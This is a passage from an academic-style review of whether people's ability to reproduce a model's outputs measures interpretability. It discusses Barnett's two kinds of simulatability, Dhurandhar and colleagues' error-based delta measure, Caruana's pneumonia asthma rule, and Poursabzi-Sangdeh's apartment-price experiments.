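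Slack and colleagues used artificial datasets simple enough for every kind of model to reach 100 per cent accuracy on the test data. Matching a model's output therefore meant giving the correct answer, as it had with Metagol's chemistry rules. The study shows which models people can follow when the models are right, but it can't show what people do when a model is wrong.

To show why these tasks are worth testing, Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence attorney whose client has received a high score from a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. She may want to check that the program calculated the score correctly, and to argue that a small change in the facts would have lowered it. Slack and colleagues claim only that the two tasks set a lower bound, so a model on which people fail them should not count as locally interpretable. This makes simulation a necessary condition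 but leaves open whether it is sufficient.

### Which tools may the person use?

Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, asks whether the user in Kim and colleagues' definition may use a tool. A user with tools can run a second copy of the same network and predict the first copy perfectly, which makes every network interpretable. Forbidding tools would make most of modern science uninterpretable, because even the best experts need computers to work out what their theories predict. He thinks the definition was clear enough for recognising images, where the only tool was eyesight, but he objects to Molnar's use of it as a general definition.

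Researchers can avoid the dilemma by fixing the tools and the time in advance, as Slack and colleagues did with their calculator and worksheet. The rules can then allow a pencil but forbid a copy of the model. However, the result holds only for those tools. The same logistic regression might pass with a calculator and fail without one, so it has no single degree of interpretability. Someone also has to justify the choice of tools by what people will have available when they use the model.

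Scorzato wants a notion of interpretability that doesn't vary with people's skills or equipment. He argues that people need to understand the causes of a model's outputs, which are its assumptions. For example, a few equations may determine everything a physics simulation does. Someone who knows the equations understands the causes, even if nobody could follow the millions of steps the computer performs. He therefore identifies interpretability with the simplicity of all the assumptions needed to reproduce the outputs. Neural networks do badly by this measure because researchers don't know which details of a network's training matter, so they have to count all of them as assumptions.

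Simplicity seems to depend on the language used to state the assumptions. A network that sorts pictures of cats from dogs would need only one number, 1/2, if each picture came with a coordinate for how strongly the network classifies it as a dog. Scorzato rules this out by requiring concepts that people can measure. Changes to a picture that people can't see may move that coordinate from almost certainly cat to almost certainly dog, so nobody could measure it by looking at the picture.

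Scorzato's proposal gives a sensible result for physics, but it doesn't help everyone who wants to predict a model. A mortgage broker who knows the few equations behind a bank's simulation still can't tell her client whether he will get the loan. Scorzato accepts that working out how every change of input would alter the output may take unlimited computing power, for scientific models as much as for neural networks. A person can therefore understand the assumptions of some models without being able to foresee their outputs, and it seems better to say which of these two abilities one means than to argue over the word "interpretability".

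### Following the steps without understanding them

The opposite case is a person who can reproduce the output without understanding it. Suppose a bank prints its model as a form. A clerk multiplies the number in box 3 by 0.2, adds the number in box 4, and ticks the left-hand square if the total is above 10. Nobody has told him that box 3 contains the applicant's income or that the left-hand square means a loan. If he is careful, he will still reproduce the model's output every time.

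Slack and colleagues gave participants inputs with names like *a* and *b*, data that described nothing in the world, and instructions on what to multiply. This was a sensible precaution against prior knowledge, but it means that participants could score high without having any idea what a model was about.

Lipton presents stepping through the calculations as only part of what full understanding requires, so the clerk doesn't refute him. He describes a separate property, decomposability, which a model has if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A model with anonymous inputs lacks it. The clerk is a problem for anyone who thinks agreement with the model's output is sufficient for interpretability. Read literally, Molnar's wording makes the clerk an excellent interpreter of the model.

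Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, describes much of what the clerk is missing. He asks how well a person understands the function that a model computes, and explicitly sets aside whether the model is right about the world. He discusses the ability to compute an output only in a footnote. His main concern is grasping, a concept he takes from philosophers of science. A person grasps a function to the extent that she can reason about it, see what happens when she changes an input, or foresee roughly how it behaves without calculating.

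He finds that people do this quite differently for linear models and decision trees, the two textbook examples of interpretable models. In a linear model, if an extra £1,000 of income adds two points to one applicant's score, it adds two points to everyone's, so an officer can learn how the model treats income from a single example. In a decision tree, an extra £1,000 may change nothing for one applicant and reverse the decision for another, so she has to see how the tree divides applicants into groups, and then which decision each group gets.

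Simple models are therefore harder to understand, or at least to give an account of, than their reputation suggests. Räz argues that interpretability comes in degrees and tends to fall as a model gets more inputs, grows larger, uses more complicated curves for single inputs, or has more complicated interactions between inputs. These factors trade off against one another. A small tree can contain interactions among several inputs and still be easy to follow, because the interactions consist of yes/no questions. He doubts that a single overall degree of interpretability exists. If he is right, the common scale that makes simulation tests attractive ranks models by how well people do one task, and a different task might rank them differently.

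The what-if question helps somewhat to distinguish people who understand the model from those who only follow its steps. People spent much less time on it than on the first question, which suggests that they weren't simply redoing the calculations. With the networks, they did better than chance when they could follow the steps, but not when they had to predict the effect of a change. The gap is only six percentage points, the missing blanks may account for some of it, and there was no gap for trees. Still, the result for the networks is what one would expect if some people had followed instructions without learning how the network behaved.

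### Models that are better than people

Barnett objected to Lipton's criterion for a different reason in a 2019 blog post, *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*. He argued that if a person can step through a model's procedure and arrive at the same output, the model can't be better than a person. His example is Monte Carlo tree search, a game-playing method in which a program explores many possible continuations and tracks which moves tend to lead to a win. People understand the method well, but a powerful version would fail Lipton's test, since otherwise a human player could match the program by carrying out the search herself.

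The argument relies on the fact that anyone who reproduces the model's output perfectly (*s* = 1) is as accurate as the model (*h* = *a*), so if nobody can be that accurate, perfect reproduction is impossible.

One commenter objected that training might find a radically simple rule that no one had known but that people could easily follow once they had it. The model would then have been better than any person and also simulatable, so Barnett's conclusion follows only if people still can't match the model after studying it. Metagol's rules, which students could often apply but almost never discover, illustrate the commenter's point on a small scale. The commenter added that deep learning doesn't work this way. Barnett's argument also holds for Monte Carlo tree search, where the program's advantage comes from how much it searches, and knowing the method doesn't let anyone search faster.

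Barnett's own remedy was to distinguish two kinds of simulatability. A model has decision simulatability if a person can step through it and reach the same output for any input. It has theory simulatability if she can study it for a few hours and then, with no further access to it, run it using a pen and blank paper, however long that takes. Tree search passes the second test because a person can remember the procedure, while a large neural network fails because she can't remember its weights.

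Other commenters replied that a large decision tree also fails, because nobody could remember all the questions and their order. Barnett agreed and said that only small trees are interpretable. The exchange shows that his two tests limit different things. Lipton limits the person's time while letting her look at the model, but Barnett's second test limits her to what she can remember, however long she takes.

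| Model | Model in hand, reasonable time | From memory, unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| Small decision tree | passes | passes |
| Full tree with ten levels of questions | passes | fails |
| Powerful Monte Carlo tree search | fails | passes |
| Large neural network | fails | fails |

The middle rows correspond to Lipton's two quantities. The tree is large but quick to run, and the search is short to describe but slow to run.

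Another objection was that a person with enough scratch paper and time can carry out any algorithm, so the useful distinction must be how far a model can be compressed. The commenter who raised this eventually settled on a measure called Kt complexity. It is the smallest value of len(*p*) + log(*t*) among all programs that produce the thing being described, where len(*p*) is the program's length and *t* is its running time. With base-2 logarithms, doubling the running time adds as much to the total as one extra bit of program. The measure combines size and time, but its weighting of the two is meant for computers and may not suit people.

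Another reply was that someone with the training data could learn the training procedure instead of the weights, and then rebuild the network by hand. Barnett answered that this would make the training transparent but not the trained model. He conceded that his definition was informal and that "practically simulatable" might have been a better term.

He also discussed a method by Wu and colleagues that trains a neural network so that a small decision tree can imitate it. A person can read the tree, but strictly speaking she then simulates the tree, not the network. One commenter put the agreement between the two at 85 to 90 per cent, and asked what happens if something goes wrong in one of the other 10 to 15 per cent of cases. Barnett replied that he had no good answer ready.

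## 2017 and 2018, the objection from accuracy

Someone who can reproduce everything a model does will also reproduce its mistakes. The main objection to human replicability as a criterion of interpretability rests on this premise and two others.

1. A person can reproduce a model's output whether or not the output is correct.
2. People who ask for an interpretation want it to help them with some task.
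3. Reproducing incorrect outputs does not help with that task.
4. Therefore, a person who can reproduce a model's output may still lack the interpretation they asked for.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute, since high agreement with a model makes a person accurate only if the model is accurate. *Proto-lm* (2023), which describes a way to build explanations into language models, gives a small example. Annotators saw explanations of a model's answers on two text-classification tasks, and the researchers recorded how often they replicated the model's output and how often they were correct. Annotators who also saw the output were slightly less accurate than those who saw only the explanation, which the researchers attribute to people copying the model when it was wrong.

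Sankaran (2024) says outright in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* that simulatability alone doesn't measure how much effort the predictions take, and that "it also ignores their accuracy". This is a single remark in a long review, and Sankaran concludes only that it leaves questions about evaluation open.

Premise 2 comes from *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, by four researchers at IBM (Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues, 2017). They write that a request for an interpretation carries an "implicit quality requirement" that the interpretation relate to the task at hand. Otherwise, they argue, anything a person could say would count as an explanation of everything else, and the concept would be pointless. In *TIP*, a longer version of the paper, Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018) asked that an interpretation give useful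 insight for the task. NIST (2021), the American standards institute, also ties interpretation to purpose, describing it as the ability to relate a model's output to what the system is for and to its users' goals, values and preferences.

Neither IBM paper makes the whole objection. They don't discuss a model that is easy to reproduce but usually wrong, and they criticize Doshi-Velez and Kim for always assuming that the recipient of an explanation is human.

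Premise 3 is the weakest. It doesn't hold for the mortgage broker, who also needs to foresee the model's mistakes. And someone checking a model may find an error by following the model to a wrong output.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues described the project and returned to some of its data.

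Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing gives 0.5. Another method produced readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

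The pattern was real because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the treatment that lowered their death rate.

The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew of ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, in which case a network might recommend sending them home too. The project went ahead with logistic regression instead. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but correcting it required changing only one weight.

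Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer kind of readable model to the records of 14,199 patients. The model gives each patient a risk score for each of 46 features, such as age or temperature, and for ten pairs of features, then adds the scores to a baseline. Each feature or pair has its own graph of scores. On test patients the AUC was 0.858, against 0.846 for random forests (which combine many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression, so the readable model lost no accuracy in that comparison. The model learned the asthma pattern again. Its graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two similar patterns that the original project had missed. A doctor who distrusts a graph can redraw or delete it without changing the rest of the model.

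This is a good reply to the objection. A readable model can be safer than an unreadable one with the same error, because people have a chance to notice the error. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) goes further, arguing that existing evaluations miss some errors because they don't cover every kind of input, and that an interpretation might predict where a model will fail. For example, anyone who reads the asthma rule can predict that the model will underrate the danger to asthma patients who stay at home. Scorzato even calls interpretability a precondition for a plausible assessment of reliability. He argues that the more complex a model is, the harder it is to check which of its many possible variations one should also have considered.

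The pneumonia case supports readability better than replicability. To reproduce the newer model's output for one patient, a doctor would have to read 56 scores off the graphs, add them to the baseline and convert the total into a probability. Nobody had to do this to notice the asthma pattern, because asthma had its own graph. The useful property was what Lipton calls decomposability, in which each part of a model has a meaning that a person can judge. Caruana and colleagues used the same method to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and that model had more than 4,000 terms. Nobody could keep them all in mind, but a doctor could still review the few that contributed most to a patient's risk.

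To recognise the pattern as dangerous, the doctor also has to know that asthma makes pneumonia worse, and a simulation test doesn't measure that knowledge.

Reading one model may not reveal the errors in another. The 2017 abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the rule-based system of the 1990s had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease. The researchers believe the neural network had learned that both lower the risk, but they recognised the problem only after seeing it in the newer model. A surprising graph can also reflect something real. Predicted risk jumps at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the jump at 67 and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, but they can't rule out that the jump at 86 is an artefact of the model.

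The asthma rule is also a problem for the objection. People who worry about accuracy usually want to compare outputs with the ground truth, but that comparison would have confirmed the rule, because the asthma patients in the hospital records did survive more often. The rule is wrong only when used to predict how patients would fare if they stayed at home. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says that a model's correctness depends on its use. The unrepaired model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. No dataset contained the ground truth the doctors needed, and hospitals usually can't ethically change patients' care to collect it.

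### Scoring the explanation and the decision separately

The asthma rule accurately described a model that gave dangerous advice. Under a single score for the explanation and the decision together, the rule would have rated lower because of the model's fault, even though the rule exposed that fault.

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a later NIST report, keep the two apart. They propose that an explainable system should

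- supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes (explanation),
- supply reasons that its intended audience can understand (meaningful),
- supply reasons that correctly reflect how it produced the output (explanation accuracy), and
- operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output (knowledge limits).

Explanation accuracy is distinct from decision accuracy, which is whether the output is correct. If a bank's model approves a reliable borrower because of her postcode, but the bank tells her it was because of her income, the decision is right and the explanation is wrong. Phillips and colleagues note that people can also be very accurate at a task without being able to say how they do it, and that they misreport which facial features they use to recognise someone.

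Phillips and colleagues list human simulatability as a way to measure whether an explanation is meaningful, which is one of their four principles. A high score is therefore evidence for that principle but little evidence for the other three, and it doesn't establish explanation accuracy. They cite Lakkaraju and Bastani's observation that an explanation can mimic a model's predictions and still mislead people. If income and postcode are correlated strongly enough, an explanation that mentions only income will let an officer predict nearly every decision of a model that uses only postcodes.

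If understanding and accuracy are scored separately, the objection is correct but does little to weaken simulation as a criterion. Simulation measures understanding, and other tests have to measure whether the model is right. Dhurandhar and colleagues instead made performance on the task part of the definition of interpretability.

### A definition based on error

Dhurandhar and colleagues ask how an observer could tell that one party has understood another. They compare the observer to a parent who judges a teacher by testing the student before and after a lesson. The change in the student's performance indicates how well the teacher taught. In their framework, the teacher is a procedure that conveys information, often taken from a complex model such as a neural network. The student is the target model, which can be a person or a simple model such as a small decision tree.

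Let M be the target model before it receives the information, M′ the target model afterwards, and *e* the expected error on the cases of interest. The procedure is δ-interpretable if M′ belongs to the same class of models as M and

*e*(M′) ≤ δ × *e*(M).

Suppose a loan officer is wrong about 40 of every 100 applicants before an explanation and 10 afterwards. The smallest δ that satisfies the inequality is 10/40, or 0.25. Lower values are better, 1 means nothing changed, and a value above 1 means the officer got worse. A caption in both papers instead describes δ as the fraction by which performance improves. That would make the officer's δ 0.75, and higher values would be better, but the formal definition and the reported results use the ratio of errors.

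The requirement that M and M′ belong to the same class prevents a procedure from replacing the student with the teacher. If the target is a linear model, the procedure can supply information that changes its weights or the facts it uses. Information about how two facts interact can't improve the model, because a linear model has no term for interactions.

The cases of interest can be the whole population or a small group of similar cases, so the definition covers explanations of both whole models and single decisions. In 2017 Dhurandhar and colleagues also called a complex model δ-interpretable if some procedure could extract useful information from it. The 2018 version applies the term to the procedure instead, which seems right because a student might learn a great deal from a network through one method and nothing through another.

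A second definition adds robustness. The motive is partly an example of Lipton's, in which borrowers manipulate a credit score by requesting higher credit limits. Let S be a sample of ordinary cases and R a sample of altered ones, which might contain deliberate manipulation, random noise or people from a different population. A procedure is (δ, γ)-interpretable if it satisfies both

*e*(M′ on S) ≤ δ × *e*(M on S)

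and

*e*(M′ on R) − *e*(M′ on S) ≤ γ × [*e*(M on R) − *e*(M on S)].

The second inequality compares how much the target model's error grows on altered cases before and after applying the procedure. Dhurandhar and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which a curve separates two groups of points, using a target model that can draw only a straight line. The procedure raised the model's accuracy from 76.6 to 78.2 per cent. When they flipped a tenth of the labels, accuracy was 71.0 per cent for the original model and 72.2 per cent for the improved one.

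The original model's error on ordinary cases was 23.4 per cent and the improved model's was 21.8 per cent, so δ = 0.93. On the altered data, the original's error rose by 5.6 percentage points and the improved model's by 6.0, so γ = 1.07. Measured by γ, the improved model is less robust, although it makes fewer errors on both sets of data. A model that got every case wrong would have no accuracy to lose on the altered data and would get a perfect γ of 0, so γ means little without δ.

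Many of the published results also list γ as 0 because there was no robustness test. In those cases Dhurandhar and colleagues treat the altered sample as identical to the ordinary one, which makes both differences zero. A reader who saw only the number could mistake a missing test for perfect robustness.

### Existing results expressed as δ

Dhurandhar and colleagues calculated δ for a range of earlier work. These are five of their cases, with performance converted to error where necessary.

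| Information | Target model | What counts as error | Before | After | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 specific diagnoses | Linear model of medical costs | Average miss as a share of average cost | 103.64% | 95.83% | 0.925 |
| Decision set | Students | Wrong answers | 50% | 3% | 0.06 |
| Decision list | Students | Wrong answers | 50% | 18% | 0.36 |
| List of up to four rules | Semiconductor engineer | Wafers outside specification | 20% | 19% | 0.95 |
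| Improved tree extraction | Listed as human | Disagreement with a random forest | 15% | 6% | 0.4 |

The medical-cost figures come from Chang and Weiner (2010), *An in-depth assessment of a diagnosis-based risk adjustment model*, which used the 2002 diagnoses of 164,562 people in Taiwan to predict the cost of each person's care in 2003. A linear model with 32 broad groups of diagnoses had an average error of 103.64 per cent of mean spending. Adding 19 specific diagnoses reduced the error to 95.83 per cent, or 0.925 times its previous value. The full model, with all 264 specific diagnoses from which the 19 were taken, did slightly worse, with an error of 96.52 per cent.

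The predictions were still poor at a value of 0.925. The average error fell from roughly 15,300 to 14,100 New Taiwan dollars, which is almost as large as mean spending, about 14,700. The example also stretches the rule about staying in the same class, because the target model gained 19 variables. Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledge that the model became more complex in the technical sense, but say that experts could still understand a model of that size.

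In the student study, 47 people answered true-or-false questions about whether patients had certain diseases. Those using a decision set, in which each rule stands alone, answered 97 per cent correctly, while those using a decision list, in which a rule applies only if none of the rules above it do, answered 82 per cent correctly. Nobody tested the students without rules, and the 50 per cent starting point is the score Dhurandhar and colleagues expected from guessing. If students had scored 80 per cent without rules, the decision set's δ would have been 0.15 instead of 0.06.

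The engineer's case is closest to what people usually want from an interpretation. Dhurandhar and colleagues derived a list of at most four rules from data on 8,926 wafers, each with thousands of measurements such as temperatures and gas flows. The engineer used the list to work out that some gas flows were at fault, and fixed them. The share of wafers within specification rose from 80 to 81 per cent, which the researchers describe as worth billions of dollars. There was only one engineer and no comparison group, so something else could have caused the rise. If the rules did cause it, this may be the most valuable result in the table, even though it has the worst δ.

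MMD-critic, Kim and colleagues' method of choosing typical examples, had a δ of 0.24 in the 2017 paper and 0.92 in the 2018 paper, on what appears to be the same test with handwritten digits. According to the 2018 paper, accuracy rose from 74.1 per cent with randomly chosen examples to 76.3 per cent with MMD-critic. The error with MMD-critic was therefore 23.7 per cent, and the 2017 figure may be that error without the division by the error for random examples. The 2017 paper concluded that people should strongly prefer MMD-critic to random selection, but a δ of 0.92 suggests only a modest advantage.

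### Teaching simple models with confidence scores

Dhurandhar and colleagues also proposed procedures that use a complex model's confidence to train a simple one. The complex model first estimates, for each training case, the probability that the recorded label is right. The simple model then trains on the same cases, each weighted by that probability. If the probability is 0.9 for one case and 0.3 for another, a mistake on the first counts three times as much. This shifts training towards clear cases and away from those that are difficult even for the complex model. A variant uses the label the complex model would choose, and gives more weight to cases where its confidence is further from 50 per cent.

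They prove limits on the simple model's error, but only by assuming that the complex model is highly accurate. In the proof, the correct labels follow the complex model's own probabilities, so the theorem does not directly cover cases where those probabilities are wrong. The experiments used real labels.

| Task | Simple model | Complex model's error | Simple model's error before | After | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
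| Pleasant or unpleasant odours | Lasso | 24% | 32% | 26% | 0.81 |
| Photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) | Smallest network tested | 15.5% | 26.9% | 23.7% | 0.88 |
| Metal etched on wafers | Decision tree | 8.8% | 25.7% | 22.9% | 0.89 |
| Home-equity credit | Decision tree | 26.6% | 28.9% | 28.4% | 0.98 |

The odour data gave thousands of chemical features for each of hundreds of molecules, along with a pleasantness rating averaged over almost 50 people. The complex model was a random forest, and the simple one was a lasso, a linear model that ignores most of its inputs. The variant method reduced the lasso's error to 27 per cent, for a δ of 0.84. The researchers then showed the lasso's five most important features to experts, who said these features described the molecules' shape and how charge moves within them. This prompted further studies and is some evidence that people learned something,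 but δ did not measure that learning.

On CIFAR-10, the researchers trained four small networks, and confidence weighting reduced the error of each, with δ between 0.87 and 0.89. Distillation, a standard method in which a small network learns to match a larger network's output probabilities, gave all four a higher error than ordinary training did. For the smallest network, the error rose from 26.9 to 34.2 per cent, a δ of 1.27.

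They also asked whether a more accurate teacher always produces a better student. They tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with five teacher networks ranging from about 1.2 million parameters down to about 25,000. The student had a single layer and about 8,000 parameters. The teachers learned from half of the training images, and the student learned from the teachers' confidence scores on the other half.

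The largest teacher was the most accurate, but the student did best with the second-smallest, which had about 50,000 parameters. With that teacher δ was 0.95, compared with 0.98 for the largest. The largest teacher's confidence was almost total on nearly 98 per cent of the images, so the weights it gave them were nearly equal and carried very little information about which images were difficult. Dhurandhar and colleagues admit that a different method might extract more from the largest network. Still, the result shows that an accurate model isn't necessarily the most useful one to learn from, so adding a test of accuracy to a test of simulation wouldn't be enough to measure how well a model teaches.

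### Weaknesses of δ

Most of these experiments had no human participants. Retraining a small network on reweighted photographs lowers δ without anyone learning anything. This is deliberate, since the 2017 paper says that the target model need not be interpretable and serves only as a benchmark for whether the information is relevant. The general definition doesn't even require a complex model, so collecting more data and retraining the same small decision tree would count as an interpretable procedure if it lowered the tree's error.

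Dhurandhar and colleagues reply that if people can already read the target model, making it more accurate without making it more complicated can improve their understanding. That is plausible for the etching data, where the engineer preferred decision trees to a much more accurate network. But the reply assumes that he could read the improved tree and would learn from it, and the experiment didn't test either assumption.

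The value of δ also depends on the starting error. Suppose an officer learns to copy the loan model that is right about 95 of 100 applicants. Her δ is 5/25, or 0.2, if she was previously wrong about 25 applicants, but 5/3, or 1.67, if she was wrong about only three, even though the explanation and her final error are the same in both cases. A δ of 0.5 can mean that errors fell from 40 to 20 in every hundred or from four to two.

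The framework handles a readable but wrong model better than a simulation test does, though not always. The officer who is right about 75 applicants unaided and then perfectly copies the 60-per-cent model has a δ of 40/25, or 1.6, which indicates harm. If an officer who had been guessing copies it perfectly, her errors fall from 50 to 40 and her δ is 0.8. The same poor model then counts as useful for teaching, much as it could pass Michie's criterion if people did badly enough without it.

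Dhurandhar and colleagues say that a δ above 1 indicates that the teacher was "interpretable but bad". This is hard to reconcile with their requirement that an interpretation help with the task, under which a harmful teacher shouldn't count as interpretable. The phrase makes sense only if interpretability means that the learner received the information, whatever its quality, which is close to what defenders of human replicability say. But a δ above 1 doesn't show that the learner received it. The officer may have learned a bad rule perfectly or misunderstood a good one, and to tell which, someone would have to measure her agreement with the model as well as her error.

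Finally, how much δ reflects accuracy depends on the error measure used to calculate it. In the tree-extraction case, researchers used the records of 578 patients to predict diabetes, and measured how closely decision trees matched a random forest. An ordinary tree scored 0.85 and a tree extracted from the forest scored 0.94, so δ = 0.06/0.15 = 0.4. The calculation doesn't use the patients' actual diagnoses, so a tree that matched the forest exactly, including its mistakes, would have had a perfect δ of 0. With this error measure, δ measures agreement, as does the normalized simulatability gain that researchers later used for language models.

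The student study has the same problem, although Dhurandhar and colleagues list its measure as classification error. The questions asked whether the information given about a hypothetical patient was enough to be sure of a disease. Since the patients did not exist, the answer key had to come from the rules. The 97 per cent therefore measures how often the students' answers agreed with the decision set, and it would have been the same if the rules had been medically worthless.

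The value of δ depends on the choice of measure even when the error concerns the real world. Chang and Weiner also reported how much of the variation in costs each model explained. The unexplained share fell from about 90 to 78 per cent when they added the 19 diagnoses, which gives a δ of 0.87 instead of 0.925. For tasks without an obvious measure, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest using people's satisfaction or their confidence in the model. An explanation that persuaded people to trust a bad model would then have a low δ.

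The pneumonia model is a hard case for δ even with recorded deaths as the measure. The asthma pattern predicted who died in the hospital's records, so if a doctor deletes it from a simple model, the model's error on those records would probably rise and the repair would look harmful by δ. Showing that the repair is an improvement would require the death rate of asthma patients who stayed at home, which can't be calculated from the records because asthma patients usually went to intensive care.

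## 2018 to 2021, experiments comparing simulation with good decisions

The objection from accuracy depends on a person being able to reproduce a model's output and still get no help from it with the task. Slack and colleagues couldn't test this in their large simulation study, because the models were accurate enough that copying them meant being right. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in which the model was sometimes badly wrong. They measured how well people predicted the model's output and how well people used it. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, and two of their three main results went against what they had expected.

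### Apartment prices, with and without the formula

Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear model. They saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. One version of the model used only two of these facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000, so it predicted $840,000 for an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet. The other version used all eight facts and kept the same weights for bathrooms and floor area.

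Some participants used the two-fact model and others the eight-fact model. Within each group, half saw the weights and half saw only a box labelled "model". A fifth group had no model. For the main comparisons, the researchers chose apartments for which the two models' predictions matched when rounded to the nearest $100,000, so everyone with a model saw the same predictions. Any difference between these four groups therefore had to come from how the model was presented.

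The first experiment had 1,250 participants, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. They practised on ten apartments, learning the true price of each. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the sale price.

Prices are numbers, so the researchers measured gaps instead of counting matches. Simulation error is the gap between a person's guess about the model's prediction and the prediction itself. It corresponds to *s* in the loan example, except that lower is better. Deviation is the gap between the person's own estimate of the price and the model's prediction. Prediction error is the gap between that estimate and the true price, which is what a buyer would care about. The first three columns of figures are averages over ten ordinary apartments, and the last is for an unusual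 apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced at $1.5 million.

| What participants saw | Simulation error | Deviation | Prediction error | Estimate for the odd apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 | $1.48m |
| Eight facts, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 | $1.38m |
| Two facts, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 | $1.36m |
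| Eight facts, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 | $1.25m |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 | – |

People who saw the short formula were the best at simulating the model, with an error between a third and a half lower than in the other groups (p < 0.001). People who saw the long formula had the highest simulation error, higher even than those who saw no weights.

Better simulation did not lead to better estimates. On ordinary apartments, the best simulators were off by $233,000 on average, and those who saw eight facts but no weights were off by $234,000. Having a model clearly helped, since people without one were off by $331,000. But the model's own average error on these apartments was about $180,000, so participants would have done better by copying its predictions.

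The researchers had expected people to follow the short, visible model more closely than the long, hidden one, but found no significant difference (p = 0.5). Participants reported more confidence in the short, visible model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

### The apartments with too many bathrooms

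The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether people would notice a bad prediction. Both had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the models gave bathrooms a large weight. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000. The two-fact model priced it at $1.19 million and the eight-fact model at $1.10 million. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. It had no true price, but they were confident that a prediction of $1.5 million was far too high.

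They had expected people who could see the weights to be better at correcting these mistakes. For the three-bathroom apartment, the opposite happened (p = 0.003). People who saw the weights gave estimates about $125,000 higher, on average, than people who didn't. The best simulators' estimates were only $20,000 below the model's price. For the two-bathroom apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's, but the estimates of those who had seen the weights were further from the true price (p < 0.001). People who had no model came closer to the true price than people who had one.

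A second experiment, with 750 new participants, used prices divided by ten in case New York prices had confused people from elsewhere. The results followed the same pattern. Simulation error was $12,000 for the short, visible formula and between $20,000 and $26,000 for the others. The model now priced the three-bathroom apartment at $150,000. The group that simulated the model best gave an average price of $146,000, and the other groups' averages ranged from $122,000 to $136,000.

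Across the four groups in the first experiment, simulation error did not predict how much people corrected the model's mistake, in either direction. The people who saw the long formula were the worst at simulating the model, and they corrected the three-bathroom price by less than either group with hidden weights. The results therefore don't show that simulating a model well makes people worse at catching its errors. Because these comparisons are between groups, they also don't show whether an individual who simulated well was more likely to miss the mistake.

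The groups with hidden weights may have benefited from misunderstanding the model. They apparently expected it to allow for the strange layout, so they guessed a lower price than it actually gave. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that this low guess, still visible on the screen, then pulled their own estimates down. Like the loan officer who mispredicts her model in cases where doing so helps her, they would have scored lower on a simulation test because of a guess that may have helped them.

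The short formula would still be the best choice for someone who, like the mortgage broker, needs to foresee the model's output, mistakes included.

### Estimating first, and a warning

The researchers had two possible explanations for the harm done by visible weights. One was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. People who simulated the model well had already guessed that it would predict nearly $1.5 million when they gave their own estimate. The other was information overload, in which the numbers on the screen distract people from the apartment and they miss that it has three bathrooms and one bedroom.

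In the third experiment, 999 people estimated all twelve prices before they had heard of any model. They then saw the model's predictions and could revise their estimates, without having to guess its output. The researchers measured how far people moved using weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.3 million has a weight of advice of 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The average weight of advice was 0.64 in both groups that could see the model's weights. When the weights were hidden, it was 0.55 for the two-fact model and 0.60 for the eight-fact model. The planned comparison, between the two-fact model with visible weights and the eight-fact model with hidden weights, was not significant (p = 0.205).

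The results are less clear in the statistical appendix, which compares all four groups. People who saw the weights moved further towards the model than people who didn't (p = 0.001). In the first experiment, however, those who saw the weights had stayed slightly further from the model on ordinary apartments (p = 0.016). Because these results conflict, neither is good evidence that visible weights make people follow a model more or less.

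This time, showing the model's weights did no detectable harm on the odd apartments. That fits the idea that people who price an apartment themselves notice its layout before they see the model. But the experiment had also stopped asking people to guess the model's prediction, so it couldn't separate the effects of overload and anchoring.

A small trial run for this experiment gave an unplanned result. Participants estimated the price of an apartment, saw the model and its prediction, revised their estimate and went on to the next apartment. The first estimates of those shown the short formula, made before they saw the model's prediction, were closer to it than those of the other groups (p < 0.001). They had probably learned the rule from earlier apartments and begun to use it themselves. This helps when the rule is good, but people can also learn a model's mistakes this way.

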